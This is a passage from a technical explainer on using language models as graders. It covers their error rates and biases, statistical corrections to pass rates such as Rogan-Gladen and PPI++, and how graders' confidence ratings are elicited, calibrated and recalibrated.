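Lopsided errors matter more when an answer has to pass every item. One wrong fail is enough to reject a correct answer, while a wrong pass gets a bad answer accepted only if the grader fails none of its other items. If errors were independent, a fully correct answer with nine items would pass GPT-5.4's grading about 37% of the time and Gemini's about 25% of the time. The errors must cluster in certain answers, though, because GPT-5.4's overall verdict matched the attorneys' on 39 of the 45 answers. Even so, the rate of wrong fails matters more for this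 kind of scoring than the balance between wrong fails and wrong passes, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate. A hospital that wants to catch every dangerous answer might reasonably pick Gemini, which wrongly passed about half as many items as GPT-5.4.

### The same graders on different tasks

A grader's error rates depend on the task as much as on the grader. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had recent models from five developers mark several kinds of undergraduate and school physics work. They then compared the models' rankings of the work with those of human markers.

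| Work marked | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| University exam answers, no solution supplied | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook answers, no solution supplied | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same answers, with the correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Scientific plots (three models) | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays, no mark scheme | −0.01 to 0.15 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the exam, school and textbook answers, so those rows may not carry over to work by real students.

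The five human markers hardly agreed with each other about the physics essays. The average correlation between two of them was 0.05. The models matched the human marks poorly, but we can't tell from this whether they are bad judges of physics essays, because the marks contain so little information about which essays were better.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models five sample scripts with their human marks. The average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. But the rank correlation stayed near zero, at 0.03. The samples brought the models' marks closer to the usual range, but the marks still did not separate good essays from bad ones, a failure that the average error alone would not reveal.

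Giving the models the correct solution helped them grade the school and textbook answers, but it didn't reduce every kind of error. The number of answers that human markers had given zero but all five models gave full marks fell from 13 to 2. However, the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one of those 12 cases, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook's answer was 9.4.

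The average error of the combined mark was 8% of the available marks when the models were given the correct solution, 13% when they were given none, and 32% when they were given a false one. The models deferred to the false solution instead of checking the physics. An evaluator who leaves last year's deadline in an answer key for election questions should expect the grader to fail chatbots that give the new date.

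### Length, position and family

Random errors blur a score, but some errors favour particular models. Three such biases have received the most attention.

Earlier studies found that model graders preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in any of their 21 graders. On MT-Bench, the correlation between extra length and the verdict was at most about 0.01. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers that had been deliberately expanded and found that three of its five graders favoured the longer version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. These findings may both be right, since ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, and deliberate expansion isolates its effect. The problem seems worse when graders handle images as well as text. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), such graders were even more sensitive to length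 than to the order of the answers. An evaluator can easily check a particular grader by padding some answers with empty sentences and grading them again.

A grader comparing two answers can favor one because of the order they appear in. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. The last two were also extremely consistent when they repeated a comparison, so repeating a test won't expose this bias.

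The usual way to correct for position bias is to grade every pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. However, *Judging the Judges* found that this cut the accuracy of three graders by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately tricky pairs. Pointwise grading avoids position bias because it scores each answer separately.

A grader's preference for its own answers, or for those of models from the same developer, is harder to avoid. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, since all the models ranked the same ones. But the study compared each model's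 rankings with those of other models, not physicians, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the others were wrong. A simple explanation for at least part of the effect is that a model that gets a fact wrong when answering tends to get it wrong again when grading.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that uncertainty by using yes/no criteria that software can check. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 got 97% of all verdicts right, so these errors were rare, but the ratio stayed well above 1 on most of the difficulty levels that the researchers examined separately. On instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve graders clearly favoured their own answers.

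The effect on a final score can still be large. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, self-grading raised GPT-5's score by about 4 points out of 100 and the score of the small model Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11. Pombal and colleagues measured these increases against a majority vote of five models because they had no expert verdicts for the full set. A similar vote on the instruction test reduced the bias but did not remove it.

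Other evidence conflicts with this. In the Durham study, the models marked AI-written essays more harshly than human-written ones, although the human markers rated the two groups about equally. Drozdov and colleagues report no leniency towards a grader's own family, because each grader agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own developer's models. But lower agreement doesn't rule out leniency, because a grader that passed too many answers from its own family would also agree less with the attorneys. Ruling it out would require counting wrong passes separately for each developer.

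### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can use simple algebra to remove the average effect of the grader's errors from a score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders.

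Let θ be the true pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The grader's passes come from two places. It passes a share $q_1$ of the answers that deserve to pass, and it wrongly passes a share $1-q_0$ of those that don't. The observed pass rate *p* is therefore, on average,

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

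Suppose a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 60% of 1,000 answers. The true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. If 500 answers deserve to pass, the grader passes 90% of them, or 450. It also passes 30% of the 500 that deserve to fail, or 150, which gives the observed total of 600.

With these error rates, the raw score is too high when the true rate is below 75%, correct when it is 75%, and too low when it is above 75%. The grader also shrinks the differences between models' scores. Two models with true rates of 50% and 60% would get raw scores of 60% and 66%. Since this grader passes 30% of the answers that should fail, a raw score well below 30% would mean that the error rates don't fit the test.

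The correction has a price in precision, because the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels. If *n* is the number of test answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of truly passing and truly failing answers in the human-labelled sample, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

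With 1,000 test answers and 100 human labels of each kind, this gives a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. The interval around the uncorrected score, 57% to 63%, is much narrower but doesn't contain the true rate. In simulations with these error rates, Lee and colleagues found that intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true rate, except near the few values where the errors cancel. A slightly adjusted version of the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

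Grading more test answers barely narrows the interval. With 10,000 in the same example, it is still about 41% to 59%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

Lee and colleagues consider whether to use a model grader at all, since expert judgments alone can give a more precise estimate. If experts judged 200 randomly chosen answers from the tested model and found that half passed, the interval would be about 43% to 57%, narrower than the corrected one. The model grader gives a narrower interval only if its error rates are low. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even then the advantage exists only for true pass rates near 50%. When both are 95%, it holds for true pass rates from about 6% to 94%. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers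 was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set.

### When error rates don't carry over

The Rogan-Gladen correction becomes more attractive if the evaluator can reuse the human labels. An evaluator could measure the grader's error rates once, on one model's answers, and apply them to the next model without collecting more labels. This works if the grader's error rates are the same for every model's answers. The evidence on family bias gives reason to doubt that, and a provider may also change the grader.

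*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can go badly wrong. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that have an answer key, so the true accuracies were known. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

| Biology questions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points |
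|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw score from the grader | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put Qwen ahead. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers made the mistake much larger. The 95% interval for Gemma's score minus Qwen's was −49 to −19 points, which would have led a reader to conclude that Qwen was far better.

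The cause is mostly a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction assumed 98.8% for both, so it treated Gemma's missing passes as wrong answers. It then magnified the error by dividing by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* was only 0.38 for Qwen's answers, so each point of error became more than two and a half points.

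If $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the amounts by which the grader's sensitivity and specificity on model A exceed those on model B, using B's error rates for A adds an error to A's score of approximately

$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

For Gemma this comes to about −46 points, which accounts for most of the actual error of −52.

Family bias doesn't explain this case. Fiedler repeated the test with Gemma 4 31B as the grader, and it also passed fewer of Gemma 3's correct answers (74.6%) than of Qwen's (97.5%). The shared correction again put Qwen ahead, by 22 points.

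Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but revealed little about the difference between the models. The estimated difference was close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. The grader's *J* on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so its verdicts on them contained almost no information that a correction could use.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each tested model, as well as the difference between the *J* values and the uncertainty of that difference. In biology, these numbers would have clearly revealed a problem. On mathematics questions they looked acceptable, yet the shared correction still put Qwen 6 to 9 points ahead when the models were practically tied. Acceptable *J* values are therefore not enough reason to trust a small difference between models' scores.

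Legal Research Bench has a milder form of this problem. GPT-5.4 grades thirteen models, and 45 answers are too few to estimate its error rates for each of them. The top two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 42.9% and 40.0%. Chance in the choice of questions could explain that gap even with a perfect grader. A modest difference in how GPT-5.4 grades their answers could also reverse the order, but it is much less likely to explain the 30 points between first and last place.

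### Other ways to use the human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* takes the grader's average score on the test answers and adds the experts' average minus the grader's average on the human-labelled sample. Suppose the grader passes 60% of the test answers and 60% of the labelled answers, while the experts pass 50% of the labelled answers. The corrected estimate is 60 + (50 − 60), or 50%.

A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

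$$\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the experts' pass rate on the labelled answers, and the two *p* terms are the grader's pass rates on the test answers and the labelled answers. The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the grader is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' verdicts. The Rogan-Gladen correction, in the same situation, divides by a number close to zero and becomes very unstable.

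In the earlier example, with 200 expert labels on a random sample of the tested model's answers, PPI++ would give an interval of about 44% to 56%. This is narrower than the interval from the Rogan-Gladen correction, and slightly narrower than the one from the expert labels alone.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated a lead of 15 points when the true lead was 5, which was outside its interval of 6 to 24 points. PPI++ was the most reliable method overall in the four subjects he tried.

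Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference goes wrong when the labelled answers are better or worse than the test answers. For example, if half the answers in the labelled sample pass, the adjustment for the same grader is −10 points. If 80% of the new test answers truly pass, the grader will pass 78% of the test answers. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form then gives 68%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct 80%.

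Lee and colleagues assume that the grader's error rates stay the same when the pass rate changes, but Fiedler shows that they can differ between tested models. For comparing two chatbots, Fiedler's advice seems better, which is to have experts label a random sample of answers from each and use PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction suits an evaluator who tests the same model on several batches of similar questions and can't pay for new labels each time. Using PPI++ with labels from another model's answers doesn't remove the need for stable error rates, because Fiedler proves that it then has to turn into the Rogan-Gladen correction to avoid bias.

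In UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, the British government's AI Security Institute proposes estimating the tested model's score and the grader's bias together, with Bayesian generalised linear models. For a pass-or-fail criterion, such a model might take the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 F$$

where *G* is 1 if a model did the grading and 0 if a person did, and *F* is 1 if the grader and the tested model come from the same family. The coefficient $\beta_1$ then measures how lenient the model grader is compared with people, and $\beta_2$ measures any extra leniency towards relatives. The result is a range of plausible values for each coefficient, with probabilities attached, instead of a single estimate.

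This approach is more flexible than the other two. It can handle 1-to-10 ratings and counts of mistakes, and an evaluator can add terms for answer length or for individual graders. It is especially useful for finding out why scores differ. But it still needs human verdicts, because an evaluator can't tell from the grades alone whether every grader is too lenient. The evaluator also has to include the right terms. Without a term for model family, a grader's bias towards models in its own family will inflate their estimated quality.

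### When the experts disagree

All these corrections treat the experts' verdict as the truth, but experts sometimes disagree. On Legal Research Bench, the attorneys' pairwise agreement implies that they split two to one on about a quarter of the items. In the Durham study, the three people who marked the school and textbook answers were unanimous on 77% of them.

Mistakes in the reference labels can cause a correction to make an accurate score less accurate. Suppose a grader is perfect, but the experts who label the sample used to check it get one label in ten wrong at random. If the sample has equal numbers of good and bad answers, the grader will appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If 80% of the answers in a later test are good, the grader will give the correct score of 80%, but the Rogan-Gladen correction will change it to 87.5%.

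If the experts disagree because of mistakes, they can discuss the disputed answers, or the evaluator can bring in another expert. But some disputes, like the one among the Thai examiners, reflect real differences in judgment, and a grader's "error" may then only mean that its verdict matched the minority's. Lee and colleagues suggest that the quantity to estimate in such cases may be the spread of human judgments. An evaluator could then report the share of experts who would pass an answer instead of a single pass rate.

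An evaluator can also measure the grader's error rates using only the items the experts agree on unanimously, then calculate the score twice, once with the disputed items counted as passes and once as fails. If the same chatbot scores higher both times, the disputed items don't affect the ranking. If the order changes, the ranking depends on how those items are judged, and collecting more human labels of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement.

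## How graders' confidence ratings are assigned and calibrated

Sensitivity and specificity describe a grader's errors on average, but they don't show which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. Many evaluators also collect a *confidence rating*, the grader's stated or inferred probability that its verdict is right.

A grader's confidence rating applies to the verdict on one answer, such as a rating of 90% on "this answer gives the wrong deadline". Evaluators also use "confidence" when they describe overall scores, as in an interval of 40% to 60% around a pass rate, and conclusions, as in "We have high confidence that the model meets the criterion."

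High confidence in individual verdicts or in the pass rate doesn't guarantee high confidence in the conclusion drawn from them. Suppose a grader passes 980 of 1,000 answers about registration deadlines and rates every verdict at 99%. The confidence interval around the pass rate is also narrow. But if the answer key contains last year's deadlines, the conclusion that the chatbot gives correct deadlines is false. The conclusion also depends on whether the test questions resemble those that voters ask, and on whether the product has changed since the test. No formula converts confidence ratings into a probability that such a conclusion is true. An evaluator who writes "high confidence" should state the exact claim, such as "at least 95% of the answers to these questions in October met the criterion", and the assumptions behind it.

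### Getting a rating from a model

The simplest method is to ask the grader for a number stating its confidence, which can be done with any closed model. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, used this method on 2,100 grading decisions from Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. High-school students had explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot, and three small models judged whether each conversation met a criterion. Each model wrote a short reason, then a verdict, then the probability from 0 to 100 that the verdict was correct. The order matters because a rating given before the verdict could not take it into account.

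The wording of the request can change the ratings a lot. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions. All five models they compared gave near-certain ratings to far fewer wrong answers when asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer with one probability. For a pass-or-fail verdict, the nearest equivalent is to ask for the probabilities of both a pass and a fail. Harmless rewording should not change a rating, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* proposes testing for this because the usual checks don't measure it.

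A confidence rating can be calculated from the grader's *token probabilities* without asking the grader for one. If the grader must end with "pass" or "fail", the rating is the probability of the likelier token divided by the sum of the two probabilities. With scores of 3 for "pass" and 1 for "fail" at a temperature of 1, the verdict is "pass" and the rating is 88%. This takes a single query, but Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that many services don't return the probabilities. Burleigh reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's API does not expose them and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. Even where they are available, they can mislead if the model has reasoned at length before its verdict, because the reasoning usually already contains the conclusion and the last token only repeats it.

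Some graders return probabilities by design. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. An evaluator should check what a number labelled "confidence" means, because it may not be the probability that the verdict is right. For yes/no questions, the paper defines confidence as $2\,|P(\text{yes})-0.5|$, so a verdict with a 90% probability of being right has a confidence of 0.8.

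*The share of repeated runs that agree* needs nothing but text. The evaluator sends the same grading request several times at a temperature above zero and counts. If $v$ is the original verdict and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the repeats, the rating is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(v_j = v)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Ten repeats multiply the cost by about ten and can only produce ratings in steps of 10%. They also measure stability, which is different from accuracy. A grader with a wrong answer key will return the same wrong verdict ten times out of ten and receive a rating of 100%.

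*Agreement across a panel* replaces the repeats with different models. If three of four graders pass an answer, the rating is 75%. This looks safer because the models come from different developers, but it relies on their errors being at least partly independent. Suppose each of three graders is right 80% of the time on a pass-or-fail question. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the shared verdict is right with probability

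$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.2^3} = 98.5\%$$

If they always make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time.

### Ratings from people

Human graders can also give their confidence as a number, but many prefer words, and one doctor's "high" may be another's "medium". An evaluator can define each word in the instructions, for example "high" for verdicts that the grader expects to be right at least nine times in ten, and then compare each grader's verdicts with reference labels. If a panel of experts upholds 64 of the 80 verdicts that a nurse marked "high", the word corresponds to 80% for that nurse, even though the instructions defined it as at least 90%. Publishing the 80% is better than publishing the word. The same procedure works for a model that states its confidence in words.

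An evaluator can also infer doubt from how human graders behave. Three experts graded each of Burleigh's 2,100 decisions. They were unanimous on 90% and split two to one on the rest, and they took noticeably longer on the split decisions. All three models also gave lower confidence ratings on those decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5's average was 83%, compared with 91% on the unanimous ones. Burleigh cautions that a long conversation might slow people down and lower a model's rating even if the model detected no real ambiguity.

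### Checking ratings against results

*Calibration* is how closely a grader's confidence ratings match how often its verdicts are right. If a grader is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Checking calibration requires reference labels.

Suppose a grader gives 100 verdicts. It rates its confidence at 95% for 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It rates its confidence at 70% for the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. A *reliability diagram* plots these results, with the confidence rating on the horizontal axis and the percentage of right verdicts on the vertical axis. If the grader were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here both points, (95, 80) and (70, 65), lie below it, so the grader is overconfident.

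*Expected calibration error* is the average vertical distance from the diagonal. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into groups with similar ratings, called bins. If bin *b* has $n_b$ of the *N* verdicts, an average rating of $c_b$ and a share $a_b$ of right verdicts, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the ratings are off by 11 percentage points on average.

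The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the rating $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right verdict rated 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, while a wrong one adds 0.95², or about 0.90. The total for the example is 0.20. On average, a grader gets its best score by giving its true probability of being right, and exaggerating or hedging makes the score worse.

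Now suppose the evaluator discards the ratings and writes 74% next to every verdict, because 74 of the 100 were right. The calibration error falls to zero, and even the Brier score improves. Yet the ratings have become useless for finding the bad verdicts. Replacing the original ratings with the observed 80% and 65% does better:

| Ratings | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
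| 95% and 70%, as given | 0.11 | 0.202 | 0.59 |
| 74% for every verdict | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 65%, as observed | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |

The last column gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures *discrimination*, or how well ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The original ratings had only modest discrimination, and correcting their calibration didn't change it.

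The Brier score reflects both properties. If *a* is the overall share of right verdicts and each bin contains a single rating, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b-a_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

For the original ratings, the three parts of the score are 0.0145 for poor calibration, minus 0.0054 for discrimination, plus 0.1924 for the grader's overall error rate. Better ratings can remove the calibration part and enlarge the discrimination part, but only better verdicts can change the error-rate part.

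Another weakness of calibration error is that it depends on how the ratings are binned. Suppose half the verdicts are rated 95% and are right 80% of the time, while the other half are rated 70% and are right 85% of the time. The calibration error is 0.15 if each half has its own bin, but zero if they share one, because the overconfidence in the first half cancels the underconfidence in the second. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) warns against relying on this measure alone.

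Definitions of "calibration" vary. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the word to mean discrimination, so a grader that is "well calibrated" by that definition could still be 20 points overconfident.

Neither measure gives special weight to errors made with near certainty. Wu and colleagues propose a score that does. A right answer rated *s* scores *s*, and a wrong one scores $s+\ln(1-s)$. A wrong answer rated 70% scores −0.5, one rated 95% scores −2.0, and one rated 99% scores −3.6. On the same factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had calibration errors of 68% and 69%, but their scores were −2.97 and −1.26 because more of Llama's wrong answers were rated close to 100%. That difference matters to an evaluator who plans to accept highly rated verdicts without checking them.

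### How good the ratings are in practice

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 graders from 2025 and earlier on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They compared a stated number, the share of ten runs that agreed and, where available, token probabilities. These are the calibration errors for six of the graders, in percentage points:

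| Grader | Verdicts right | Stated number | Ten runs | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 | 14 | – |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

The accuracy figures are from the test with stated numbers. Most graders were heavily overconfident, often giving ratings of 90% or more to verdicts that were right far less often. Six of the 14 scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Either the pairs systematically mislead weak graders or the scoring penalizes something besides a wrong choice. Either way, the test is unusually hard, so the errors in ordinary grading may not be this large.

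No method was best for every grader, but the stated number had a lower calibration error than ten runs for nine of the 14. This seems to contradict research on models that answer questions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* found that agreement across samples was the best-calibrated method and that stated confidence was biased. Bouchard and Chauhan also found that methods based on repeated answers or token probabilities beat asking a model to judge correctness. A likely explanation is that graders have fewer ways to be wrong. A model that doesn't know a date may give a different wrong date each time, so the disagreement shows that it doesn't know. A grader choosing between two verdicts has only one wrong option, and if it is biased toward that option, it picks it repeatedly.

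Burleigh's results look very different. The reference label was the majority verdict of the three experts:

| Grader | Verdicts right | Calibration error | AUROC | Distinct ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.042 | 0.857 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.073 | 0.757 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.097 | 0.678 | 3 |

The first two graders were slightly underconfident, and Haiku's ratings separated right from wrong verdicts well. Flash-Lite reported about 99% confidence in nearly every verdict. Its calibration error was below 0.10 only because the task was easy enough for it to be right nine times in ten.

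Flash-Lite did much worse on harder material. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always gave a rating of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with the one human tester, who scored 0.105. These models were answering questions, not grading, so the ranking may not carry over to graders. The baseline for pass/fail grading is also different, because guessing at random with a rating of 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

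The contrast between JudgeBench and the Khan Academy conversations fits the *hard-easy effect*, which psychologists found in people in the 1970s. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 models. On average, the models gave a rating of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but all except one small model were consistently underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. On the hardest version of a task about guessing a person's age at death, the average rating was 34%, while the true probability from actuarial tables was about 10%. One explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes the ratings, so the ratings end up too high on hard material and too low on easy material.

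In one test that resembles grading, the models received 2,000 answers, half of them deliberately false, and estimated the probability that each was correct. Their average estimate was well above the true share of correct answers. In a grader, this overconfidence amounts to leniency, because the grader is rating how likely the answer is to be correct, not how likely its own verdict is to be correct.

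### A study that left the ratings out

Some researchers collect confidence ratings but decide not to rely on them. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a habit planted in one model, such as ending answers with a follow-up question, passes to other models trained on its output. A grader, gpt-oss-120b, judged 35,343 answers, giving each a verdict, a confidence rating, a quotation as evidence and a one-sentence reason. None of the published results use the confidence ratings.

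Yang and colleagues do not treat the judge's confidence ratings as probabilities, because earlier research found that models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated and correlates only weakly with correctness. Doing so, they write, "would over-claim what the judge actually exposes". They relied instead on a comparison between the judge and three human raters on 200 answers, where kappa was 0.84 for one rubric and 0.78 for the other. They kept the ratings for possible later uses, such as giving borderline verdicts less weight.

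The decision was reasonable, although the second reason is too sweeping for current models, given how well Haiku's ratings worked in Burleigh's test. The human labels could have shown, at least roughly, whether gpt-oss-120b's ratings were informative on this task. But if 200 verdicts are evenly divided between yes and no, a kappa of 0.84 leaves only about 16 disagreements with which to check the ratings. A study that needs only an average rate also gains little from knowing which individual verdicts are doubtful.

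### Recalibration and its limits

*Recalibration* replaces each rating with a better-calibrated one, using a rule fitted to a human-labelled sample. The common rules differ in how flexible they are. For a rating *s*, logit(*s*) is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and σ is its inverse, which converts the result back into a probability.

*Temperature scaling* changes a rating *s* to $\sigma(\text{logit}(s)/T)$, where *T* is the only number to fit. When *T* is above 1, all ratings move towards 50%. With *T* = 2, the 95% and 70% from the worked example become 81% and 60%, and the Brier score falls from 0.202 to 0.188. *Platt scaling* uses $\sigma(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b)$, where *b* can also shift all the ratings up or down. *Isotonic regression* can fit any rule that never reverses the order of two ratings. In the example it would produce exactly 80% and 65%.

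Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error without making the ratings informative. On the factual questions, Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression to cut GPT-4o mini's calibration error from 89% to 4%. Its score under their own measure rose from −3.86 to 0.001, barely above the zero that a model would get by declining every question. GPT-4o mini was right only about 9% of the time, so recalibration mainly showed that almost none of its answers deserved trust.

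All these rules assume that a given rating means the same thing in the new material as it did in the labelled sample. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested that assumption with 13 graders and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summaries. Each grader gave the probability that an answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab fitted a rule on one task, applied it to another, and checked whether the Brier score became worse than with no recalibration. They did this 1,176 times. In the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small graders, the share that became worse was:

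| Where the labels came from | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Another task, 24 labels | 13% | 34% |
| The new task, 16 labels | 9% | 12% |

The paper's headline comparison, 34% against 9%, changes both the method and the source of the labels. With Platt scaling in both cases, local labels cut the risk by almost two thirds. With temperature scaling, the difference between 13% and 9% is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

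Temperature scaling probably transfers better because the original ratings were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a grader would get by always answering 50%, so moving the ratings towards 50% nearly always helps. Transferred rules can help better graders less and harm them more. For four stronger models, a Platt rule from another task made the ratings worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the test, such a rule raised the Brier score by 0.05 on average, while a rule fitted to 16 labels from the new task lowered it by 0.05 and never made it worse.

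Afrin and Shihab prove that an evaluator can't safely skip labeling a new task just because the grader's ratings look similar to those on the old one. Suppose a grader rates half the answers 25% and half 75%, and on the old task these ratings are exactly right. On the new task it gives the same mix of ratings, but the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those rated 75% are correct 25% of the time. Half the answers are correct on both tasks, yet every rating on the new one is off by 50 points. An evaluator can detect this only with labels from the new task. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the related point that calibration depends on the set of questions used to measure it.

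In an election test, therefore, a rule fitted to answers about registration deadlines shouldn't be used for answers about candidates' records without new labels. Labeling sixteen answers takes so little work that there is rarely a good reason to skip it, though a sample that small can support only a very simple rule.

### Intervals around a single grade

When the grader gives marks on a scale, a range is more useful than a probability that the mark is right. *Conformal prediction* computes this range from the grader's past errors. The evaluator collects human marks for *n* answers and sorts the absolute differences between the human's and the grader's marks from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the difference at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$, which is the 90th smallest when there are 99 labelled answers. If that difference is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale,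 a new answer that the grader marks 7 gets an interval of 5.5 to 8.5.

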